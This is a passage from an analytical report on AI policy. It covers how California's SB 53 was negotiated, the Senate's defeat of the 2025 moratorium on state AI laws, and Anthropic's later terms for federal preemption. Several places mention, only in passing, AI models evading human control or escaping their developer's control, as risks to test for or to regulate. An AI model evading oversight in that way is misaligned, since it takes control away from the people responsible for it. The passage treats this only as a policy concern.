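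Wiener explained the change on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly", so SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A company that chose not to have a safety policy would have to admit it publicly, and he expected few or none to do so.

SB 53 resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, but without the liability. It punishes roughly the violations that Anthropic had wanted the state to act on before any harm occurred. It also includes three of the four changes that Anthropic requested and Wiener refused in 2024. Developers get 15 days to report most incidents, cloud companies need not check their customers, and the definition of catastrophic risk has no catch-all category and excludes lawful activity by the federal government. SB 53 partly makes the fourth change, which was to narrow whistleblower protection.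 But Anthropic was not the only critic of the provisions it wanted changed.

The other major influence was the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Wiener said two of the three had opposed SB 1047.

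Wiener introduced SB 53 with only the least controversial parts of the old bill, the CalCompute public computing cluster and the whistleblower protections, and waited for the experts' advice. The experts published their final report on June 17, 2025. They endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents. By July 8, SB 53 included safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting.

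He did not follow all of the experts' advice. They favoured independent assessment of developers' safety practices, but the final law does not require it. They also warned against thresholds based on company size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that without audits, enforcement was more "trust" than "verify". The three leaders were more positive, saying in a joint comment in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

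### What the trade groups wanted

The Assembly committee's September analysis listed Chamber of Progress, CTA, the software group BSA, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and a Los Angeles business federation as opposed to the bill. It listed TechNet, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Insights Association as "oppose unless amended". The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) put the critics in a single list of opponents and left out Chamber of Progress, although it quoted that group's letter at length.

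In a joint letter about the September 5 version, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet acknowledged that Wiener had improved the bill, but still wanted it to regulate models by their risk rather than their developer's size. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model, and quoted the working group's warning about size thresholds. They had a point, but overstated it by describing smaller developers as excluded. A small company that crosses the computing threshold still has to publish a basic report, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers.

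The three groups also asked for these changes:

- The original developer should not be responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified.
- Companies should be able to withhold trade secrets and security information without justifying each redaction.
- The state should rely on existing whistleblower law, with no special rules for one industry.
- Penalties should apply only to material failures, and companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation.
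- The 15-day deadline for incident reports should be flexible, since an investigation may take longer.

Some of these complaints were weaker than they looked. The groups objected to a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, but that is the maximum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. A developer that learns more after 15 days can amend its report. The groups also cited the working group's warning about disclosing specific vulnerabilities as a reason to drop the quarterly summaries, but those go to the state in confidence. Their worry that hackers might steal the summaries from the state was more reasonable.

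Chamber of Progress objected to the whole approach. It found the definition of catastrophic risk vague and considered a model's evasion of human control too abstract to regulate. It predicted that planning for speculative misuse would burden startups, that explaining redactions might reveal business secrets, and that the uncertainty could push AI development out of California. Its letter also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was no longer in the bill by September. The argument about startups was also much weaker by then, because the heavier duties applied only above a $500 million revenue threshold.

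### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) gave two main reasons for supporting SB 53. The bill would require by law what Anthropic and other leading developers already did voluntarily, such as publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models. It would also counter competitive pressure, which might otherwise give companies with increasingly powerful models a growing incentive to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Amodei told KQED (2025), a San Francisco public broadcaster, that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its rigid testing rules would soon have become outdated.

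Anthropic agreed with the trade groups that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but said that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It urged California to pass SB 53 as it stood while TechNet, which Anthropic had joined the year before, was still asking for amendments.

Anthropic also suggested ways to strengthen the law later. It worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. Wiener's final amendments had just moved the bill in the opposite direction on the last two points by simplifying the disclosures and removing the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Anthropic did not ask him to restore the audits or the higher fines.

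Anthropic's wish for adaptable rules was also a change from 2024, when it wanted to drop the proposed regulator and let the state raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 28, 2025 | Senate passes an early version, 37–0 |
| June 17 | Working group publishes its final report |
| July 16 | Assembly privacy committee approves the bill, 10–0, and adds audits from 2030 and a $100 million revenue threshold |
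| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it, 11–1; the audits go and the revenue threshold rises to $500 million |
| September 5 | Wiener's last amendments, including narrower incident reporting and whistleblower protection |
| September 8 | Anthropic endorses the bill |
| September 11 | Assembly privacy committee approves it again, 12–1 |
| September 12 | Assembly passes it, 59–7 |
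| September 13 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29–8 |
| September 29 | Newsom signs it |

The vote counts come from PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025), a legislative tracker. The Assembly count is lower in San Francisco Public Press (57–7) and in the Senate floor analysis (45–7).

Wiener cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million at least three days before Anthropic announced its support. The July 8 text left the amount blank, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its July hearing. The committee's September analysis lists the reduction among the changes since that hearing and describes the $1 million limit as part of the September 5 text.

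Wiener also did not change the bill after Anthropic publicly endorsed it. The legislature passed the September 5 version, so the endorsement cannot have weakened or strengthened the text. Private promises of support might have, and so might the technical assistance that Wiener's spokesman Erik Mebust confirmed Anthropic had given.

Nobody has said publicly who requested which edit. Mebust told San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and that Wiener had also held talks with TechNet. When the outlet asked who had requested individual changes, a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer these questions". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, said AI companies had pressed for narrower whistleblower protection, but did not name them. In 2024,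 Anthropic had wanted contractors removed from those rules. But the Assembly committee wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which points more towards the trade groups and the companies behind them.

### How much did the endorsement matter?

SB 53 would probably have passed the legislature without Anthropic's endorsement. Eleven of the 12 Appropriations Committee members who voted had backed the bill ten days before Anthropic did. SB 1047 had also passed both houses without an outright endorsement from Anthropic, and its final Senate vote of 30–9 was almost identical to SB 53's. The Assembly supported SB 53 more strongly than SB 1047, which it had passed 48–16, but SB 53 was also a much milder bill.

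Newsom was the main obstacle, and KQED reported on the day of the endorsement that Anthropic's support might help persuade him. He never said that it had. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) credited the working group with providing a roadmap. He also praised a provision letting developers follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, and asked the legislature to align the law with any federal standards at least as protective. He did not mention Anthropic. Governors have little reason to thank a company for supporting a law that regulates it, so this omission is only weak evidence that the endorsement did not sway him.

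Wiener was warmer, calling Anthropic a "courageous and steadfast champion" of responsible innovation and saying he was grateful for its support. But he didn't claim that the endorsement saved the bill, and his office made little use of it after the legislature voted. The press release it issued while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill quotes eight supporters, including academics, startup founders and the head of a foundation, but nobody from Anthropic.

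Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark claimed a broader role for the company, saying it had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. That is plausible, but Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* reported on August 27, 2025, that Wiener was himself negotiating with the bill's technology opponents and trying to win over Newsom.

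Other factors explain Newsom's signature at least as well as Anthropic's endorsement does. SB 53 did not impose the liability that had alarmed the industry, and Newsom could present it as the product of a report he had commissioned. He was also much less likely to veto a bill he had helped to shape. His office had taken part in the discussions over the amendments, and Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation".

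Opposition to SB 53 was also weaker than opposition to SB 1047. San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered against SB 1047, while the Assembly committee listed nine critics of SB 53, four of which were open to a deal. Transformer reported that companies complained mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers comply through federal or European arrangements instead, and Meta called the law a positive step after he signed it.

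Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer shortly before the endorsement that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign the bill by the end of September. This was one person's guess, and Ball may have expected Anthropic to support the bill. But if he was roughly right, the endorsement raised the bill's chances by at most 25 percentage points, and probably by far less.

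The endorsement could still have helped Newsom politically. Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, had said that the governor "needs money from the tech industry". Signing a bill that every major developer opposed would have been awkward for a governor in that position. After Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, opponents could no longer say that no leading AI company would accept the law. Anthropic was also a fast-growing San Francisco employer and one of the few companies that would face the law's strictest requirements. Its qualified letter on SB 1047 had given Newsom much less political cover.

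### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. There is still little official information about how well it works. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly anonymised summaries of incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Outsiders cannot count the underlying reports before then because they are exempt from California's public records law. The Department of Technology has until the same date to make its first recommendations on whether to change the thresholds.

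The available evidence does not show that the harms the trade groups predicted have occurred, but some of them would be hard to detect. The Attorney General would have to bring a civil action to fine a developer $1 million for a clerical mistake, and that would probably become public. A leak of confidential risk summaries, however, might stay secret for much longer. If a developer moved work out of California, it would be hard to tell how much of the decision was due to SB 53 rather than taxes, energy prices or the cost of housing for engineers.

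In late 2025, two of SB 53's critics lobbied New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to bring that state's stricter AI safety bill into line with SB 53, San Francisco Public Press reported. They were OpenAI and Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. The New York bill allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, so they may simply have preferred the weaker of the two laws. Even so, they were asking another large state to copy rules that the trade groups had described as a threat to innovation.

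## What part did Anthropic play in defeating the 2025 ban on state AI laws?

In the spring and summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban would almost certainly have covered SB 53 and could have made it unenforceable from the day Newsom signed it. Anthropic lobbied against the ban, Amodei criticised it in the New York Times, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic probably played a small part. A few Republican senators decided the matter, and they talked mostly about musicians, children and their own states' laws.

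### The House ban and the Senate's rewrite

The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on May 13, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* by Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The full House passed the package 215–214 on May 22. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, but that would not have protected SB 53, whose fines are civil.

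The ban would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 laws that the ban would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). They ranged from bans on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to rules for self-driving vehicles.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A plain ban on state laws had little to do with the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, attached money to it. His version, released on June 5, made a ten-year "temporary pause" a condition of receiving funds from a federal broadband programme. Gabriel Weil, a law professor,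 said in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* that the new money was a "fig leaf" and that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, would probably reject it, but the parliamentarian accepted it.

Senators disagreed about how much money a state would lose by continuing to regulate AI. Cruz described a $500 million programme that states could decline. Cantwell argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could withhold a state's other broadband money until it accepted the new funds and the moratorium attached to them. The provision never took effect, so neither reading was tested. But a governor counting on broadband grants had reason to worry even if Cantwell's reading was only plausible.

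Cruz tried to calm critics on June 25 by specifying that states could keep "tech-neutral" laws, such as those for general consumer protection. A week earlier, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had doubted that such an exception would be enough. He predicted that technology companies would invoke the moratorium in any consumer case that involved AI, and he doubted that older laws could keep up with new products.

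### The Blackburn–Cruz deal and its collapse

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the moratorium's most persistent critics in her party. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians and others against unauthorised AI imitations of their voices and likenesses. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted general laws on subjects such as online child safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name or voice.

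The exemption applied only to laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", a condition quoted in full in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. A coalition of more than 130 child-safety and consumer organisations pointed out that many recent laws deliberately burden AI systems to address problems caused by algorithms, so they would fall outside the exemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought that even the ELVIS Act was at risk. Both statements appear in the committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

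Calemine (2025) told senators on behalf of the AFL-CIO, a union federation, that the compromise was in one way worse than the original because it could have stopped people from using long-standing common law, such as negligence law, against companies whose AI had harmed them. Cantwell went further and said that states and parents would have to prove that a law did not unduly burden the company. The clause she quoted does not assign the burden of proof, but it would have given companies a new argument in almost any lawsuit about AI, so the critics were right to be alarmed.

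Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of June 30, about a day after making it. She said in a statement to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

A few hours later, during an all-night session of votes on amendments, Blackburn moved to strike the whole provision, joined by Cantwell, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Congressional Record, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. News reports differ on whether the Senate struck a ten-year or a five-year pause. It was probably the ten-year one, since the five-year compromise was a separate amendment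 that Blackburn had dropped. The House accepted the Senate's bill on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

The 99–1 vote overstates the Senate's opposition to the moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that the measure failed because of how it was drafted to fit the reconciliation rules, and that many senators still favoured a ban. Cruz's vote against the measure supports this, since he had championed it for weeks and later promised to bring it back. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, he and his allies had little to gain from voting for an unpopular provision that was going to lose.

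### Who supported the moratorium

The Senate Commerce Committee, under Cruz, published a list of 41 supporters. Besides ITI, CTA, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, it includes TechNet, NetChoice, the software association SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Many of the others had little to do with building AI, such as the Meat Institute, the Independent Petroleum Association of America and a group of food-equipment manufacturers. Two associations of apartment owners had a more obvious interest, because Colorado and several cities had banned the use of algorithms to set rents, and Cantwell listed those bans among the laws the moratorium would block.

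TechNet's place on the list means that Anthropic was probably dissenting as a member, as it had over SB 1047.

Some of the listed groups expressed stronger support than others. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes CTA urging Congress to "preserve the 10-year moratorium" in the final bill. The passage that Cruz's staff quoted from ITI in the same release praises the $500 million for AI infrastructure and asks for a "predictable national framework", but does not mention a ban on state laws.

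CCIA is not on the list, but it welcomed the House version. On the day the House committee acted, CCIA president Matt Schruers said the group was "encouraged by the proposed moratorium on inconsistent AI regulatory processes" (CCIA, 2025). His statement was not a campaign for the Senate text, which did not yet exist.

Chamber of Progress is also missing from the list, and its position is not established. Its opposition to both California bills suggests that it would have liked the moratorium. But it had good reason to stay quiet, because it describes itself as centre-left and the moratorium was part of a Republican tax bill that Democrats opposed as a bloc.

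Supporters of the ban mostly argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules. NetChoice called the burden "impossible" and said a pause would give the federal government time to develop a national approach. In a coalition letter to the Senate, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) cited its own finding that 25% of small-business owners were avoiding AI tools because of legal or compliance worries. That figure is limited evidence of a burden from state AI laws, since those owners might have been worried about copyright, privacy or federal law.

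The patchwork of conflicting rules was also mostly hypothetical in 2025, at least for companies that develop AI models. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, found that most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children. Only Colorado had imposed broad duties on developers. They also found that when Congress overrides state law on a new technology, it usually replaces it with a federal rule, which the moratorium did not do.

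On June 25, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that companies had "largely deferred" to trade groups to do the lobbying, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a telecommunications and internet group. However, Fred Humphries, a Microsoft vice president, publicly warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", and the investor Marc Andreessen used social media to promote the ban. The ban was a top priority for Meta and Microsoft, but they had less to lose if an association argued for it. Anthropic couldn't rely on the associations to argue its position because they supported the ban.

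### Anthropic's lobbying and Amodei's article

Anthropic first lobbied against the ban in private. On May 30, eight days after the House vote, Albergotti (2025) reported in Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company had been urging members of Congress to vote against the preemption measure. He cited two people familiar with the matter, and Anthropic declined to comment. The lobbying had already annoyed White House officials.

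Albergotti named two Anthropic policy staff who had previously worked for Republicans, the lobbyist Mary Croghan and the legislative analyst Benjamin Merkel. Their Republican connections could have been useful, since Republicans were the only senators who needed persuading. But he did not say in his article which members Anthropic approached or whether it changed anyone's mind.

Amodei made the company's opposition public on June 5, in a New York Times opinion article published the same day Cruz's committee released the Senate text. He called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that he thought could fundamentally change the world within two years. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the ban would give the country "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

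Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the motives behind the moratorium "understandable", since its supporters wanted to avoid inconsistent state laws, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. Instead of a ban, he proposed that the White House and Congress write a federal transparency standard for AI companies so that the public could see emerging risks, according to LeadingAge Ohio's *Anthropic CEO Says Proposed 10-year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025).

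Amodei wrote before Blackburn and Cruz made their deal, but most of his reasoning also applies to it. A five-year ban is still long if AI could transform the world in two, and the deal contained no federal safety rules either.

### How senators used the article

Opponents in the Senate quoted several sentences of the article in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a release from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Amodei is listed ninth, after the Teamsters union, the Consumer Federation of America and the National Conference of State Legislatures, among others. He is the only AI developer on the list, which explains his value to Cantwell. Supporters argued that American AI companies needed the moratorium to compete with China, but the head of a leading one was asking Congress not to pass it.

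Amodei appears much less often in the rest of the opponents' material. Cantwell, Blackburn and two state attorneys general did not mention him or Anthropic at their June 18 press conference, thirteen days after his article appeared. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* lists 17 Republican governors first, followed by 40 state attorneys general and 260 state legislators. The committee's collection of reactions to the five-year deal quotes child-safety groups, unions and a church ministry, but no AI company.

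The senators' examples were also very different from Anthropic's usual concerns. At the press conference, Cantwell described a constituent who had paid a swindler posing as the actor Kevin Costner, and Skrmetti talked about price-fixing by meat producers and landlords. Cantwell's long list of threatened laws covered robocalls, rent-setting, election deepfakes and chatbots for children, but included nothing about catastrophic risks from frontier models, although SB 53 was already before the California legislature. Senators may have privately shared Amodei's fears, but they evidently did not think those fears would win votes.

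Their reasoning did overlap with Amodei's on one point. Blackburn said that until Congress passed its own protections for children and online privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". That is close to Amodei's complaint about the lack of a federal plan. But the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, made the same objection. It was an obvious objection to a ban that offered no federal rules in place of state laws, and Blackburn did not need Anthropic to suggest it.

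### What moved the Republicans

Democrats were united against the tax bill, so the moratorium depended on Republicans, who could lose only three of their senators. By June 25, Bloomberg Government had found at least four with reservations about the moratorium. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to strip it out. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to remain free to innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years might be too long. A shorter pause could have settled Johnson's doubts in particular, which made the deal with Blackburn so dangerous for the moratorium's opponents.

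State officials probably did the most to make Republicans uneasy about the ban. Axios (2025) reported that the Republican objectors thought their states had valuable AI rules and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Governors and attorneys general could press both points with an authority no company had, and many were Republicans themselves. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary, led the Republican governors' letter. After the vote she called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors", according to PBS News. About half of the 260 state legislators who wrote to Congress were also Republicans.

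Musicians influenced the dispute mainly through Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state is home to Nashville, the center of country music, and she spoke about singers and songwriters at nearly every stage. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), also put Tennessee's creators and children in its headline. Without the state's ELVIS Act, Blackburn might not have become the moratorium's most effective Republican opponent.

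Those interests explain why Blackburn opposed the moratorium, but she also had them in mind when she made the deal with Cruz, so they don't explain what changed over the following day. Child-safety groups attacked the "undue or disproportionate burden" wording almost at once, and Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the text without its input. This criticism was damaging for Blackburn, who had justified her opposition partly as a defence of children.

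Blackburn was also under pressure from the populist right. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, campaigned against what they called an "AI amnesty" on Bannon's programme, *War Room*. By Davis's own count, which he gave to The Verge, 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists gave the two men all the credit for the moratorium's collapse, which overstates their role, since 260 state legislators and several senators had come out against it by early June. But Bannon and Davis spent the final day pressing Blackburn on air and behind the scenes, and their campaign fits the timing of her reversal better than a newspaper article from June 5 does.

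Trump could have made it harder for Republicans to defect. Axios (2025) noted after the vote that his advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported a ban on state rules, as did Lutnick, but that Trump never said anything specific about the moratorium. Republicans could therefore remove the provision without openly defying him, and he still got his tax bill.

Anthropic may still have had some influence. Its lobbyists may have reassured a wavering senator that an important AI company could accept state laws. Amodei's article also made it harder to claim that the whole industry wanted the ban, which may have helped persuade senators who cared about competition with China, though probably not Bannon's audience, which was campaigning against technology companies in general. But Blackburn, Cantwell and Sanders did not credit Anthropic in their public explanations, and the opposition would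 have been broad without it.

Albergotti had predicted in May that Anthropic's federal lobbying "probably won't make much of a difference". He thought the measure faced such high hurdles in Congress and the courts that opposing it might be unnecessary. The measure did fail, but it came closer to passing than he expected. The parliamentarian allowed it, and Blackburn, its leading Republican critic, supported it for about a day. Opposing it was therefore worthwhile, although the most important opposition came from people with more influence over Blackburn than Anthropic had.

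## On what terms would Anthropic accept federal preemption?

Anthropic has not objected to federal preemption as such. In his June 2025 article against the moratorium, Amodei said that the national transparency standard he was proposing, outlined in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, could replace state laws. Over the next year and a half, Anthropic's conditions for accepting preemption grew from disclosure to independent testing, and then to a government power to stop a model's training. In between, a leaked draft bill suggested that its lobbyists might settle for much less.

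### What each side wanted from a deal

Companies and safety advocates can bargain over preemption because companies want to avoid fifty sets of rules and safety advocates want national rules that no single state can write. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied earlier preemption laws and found that such deals are most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any one federal rule. The best time for a deal seems to be after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they are entrenched.

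The trade groups that backed the moratorium asked for a limit on the states first, whereas Anthropic wanted Congress to pass federal rules before, or together with, any such limit.

Anthropic's federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, later said the company had held since 2024 that only "a very strong federal standard" could justify overriding state law on AI safety. Its position changed more than that suggests. Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard in 2025, and California enacted a similar one three months later in SB 53. Once several states had such laws, a federal version would have added little except uniformity, so Anthropic had good reason to ask for more than transparency.

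### From the defence bill to the White House framework

In the autumn of 2025, Republicans tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. CCIA welcomed the effort. But the defence bill, unlike the summer's budget package, needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, said this meant Republicans would have to win over seven Democrats, and thought the attempt unlikely to succeed. Congress left the moratorium out of the bill.

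President Trump declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. A month later he signed an executive order meant to create a "minimally burdensome" national framework (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect on schedule in January.

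On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking it to replace the patchwork of state laws with a more uniform federal approach. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) says that the framework had no legal force and that companies should expect state requirements to continue for now. TechNet responded with a statement from its president, Linda Moore. The group had backed the moratorium, so its goal was close to the administration's.

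Anthropic's general rule implies that it opposed both the defence bill attempt and the executive order, since neither came with federal safety requirements for AI developers, but this is an inference from its other statements. Its response to the administration's request for legislation is much better documented, because it published its own detailed terms in June.

By then the White House was reportedly considering another bargain, in which large technology firms would support a package of online safety bills and receive some preemption in return. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) urged the companies to refuse. Such a deal would not have met Anthropic's condition either, because protecting children online does not address catastrophic risks from frontier models.

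The draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), came closer to what Anthropic wanted. It combined national rules for frontier developers with three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Safety advocates were divided or unhappy. LawAI's Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft as written would do more harm than good (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

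### The June 2026 proposal

On June 10, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). In an essay published the same day, Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

The rules in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with hardly any sales, to which SB 53's strictest duties would not apply.

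Under Anthropic's proposal, covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, as in California, and a report every six months on the risks that remained after their safeguards. The proposal would also broaden the definition of a reportable incident so that the theft of a model's weights would count by itself, which it does not under SB 53.

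The largest addition was independent evaluation, which Wiener had dropped from SB 53. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with an outside evaluator that had no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. Anthropic acknowledged that developers might seek out lenient evaluators. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random.

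Anthropic also thought there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, but it gave lawmakers several options instead of a single plan. An agency might fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first and bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. These safeguards recall Anthropic's distrust of the Frontier Model Division, the regulator it asked California to abolish in 2024, though its position had changed considerably since then.

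Anthropic attached four limits to preemption:

- The federal law would have to match or exceed the strongest measures in the framework.
- It could displace state law only on the specific functions Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting.
- Courts would resolve ambiguities in favour of the states.
- Complying with the federal law would not protect a company from liability under state law.

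On these terms, Congress could replace California's rules on frontier safety frameworks with stricter national ones. But California could still regulate chatbots for children, and the family of someone harmed by a chatbot could still sue its developer for negligence.

The first condition was ambiguous. The framework's section on blocking models listed several enforcement options, so lawmakers could choose the weakest and still say they were following Anthropic's advice. On a stricter reading, "the strongest measures" would have to include a workable power to stop a dangerous model, which Anthropic's own draft bill lacked in October.

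### The leaked draft bill

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, turned the frontier part of the earlier proposal into the FRONTIER Act. It combined independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

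Anthropic was meanwhile showing congressional offices its own draft bill. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

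Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identified SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the main laws it would have overridden. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 thirteen months earlier. The FRONTIER Act would have displaced largely the same laws as the draft.

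In exchange, developers would have had to let independent evaluators examine them and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and developers could pay them if payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had warned about the same problem in June, but the draft did not include the remedies it suggested.

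Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have acted to block a model, and only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The damage and casualty thresholds came from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the disasters a developer must plan for well before one is imminent, whereas the draft used them to limit when the government could intervene.

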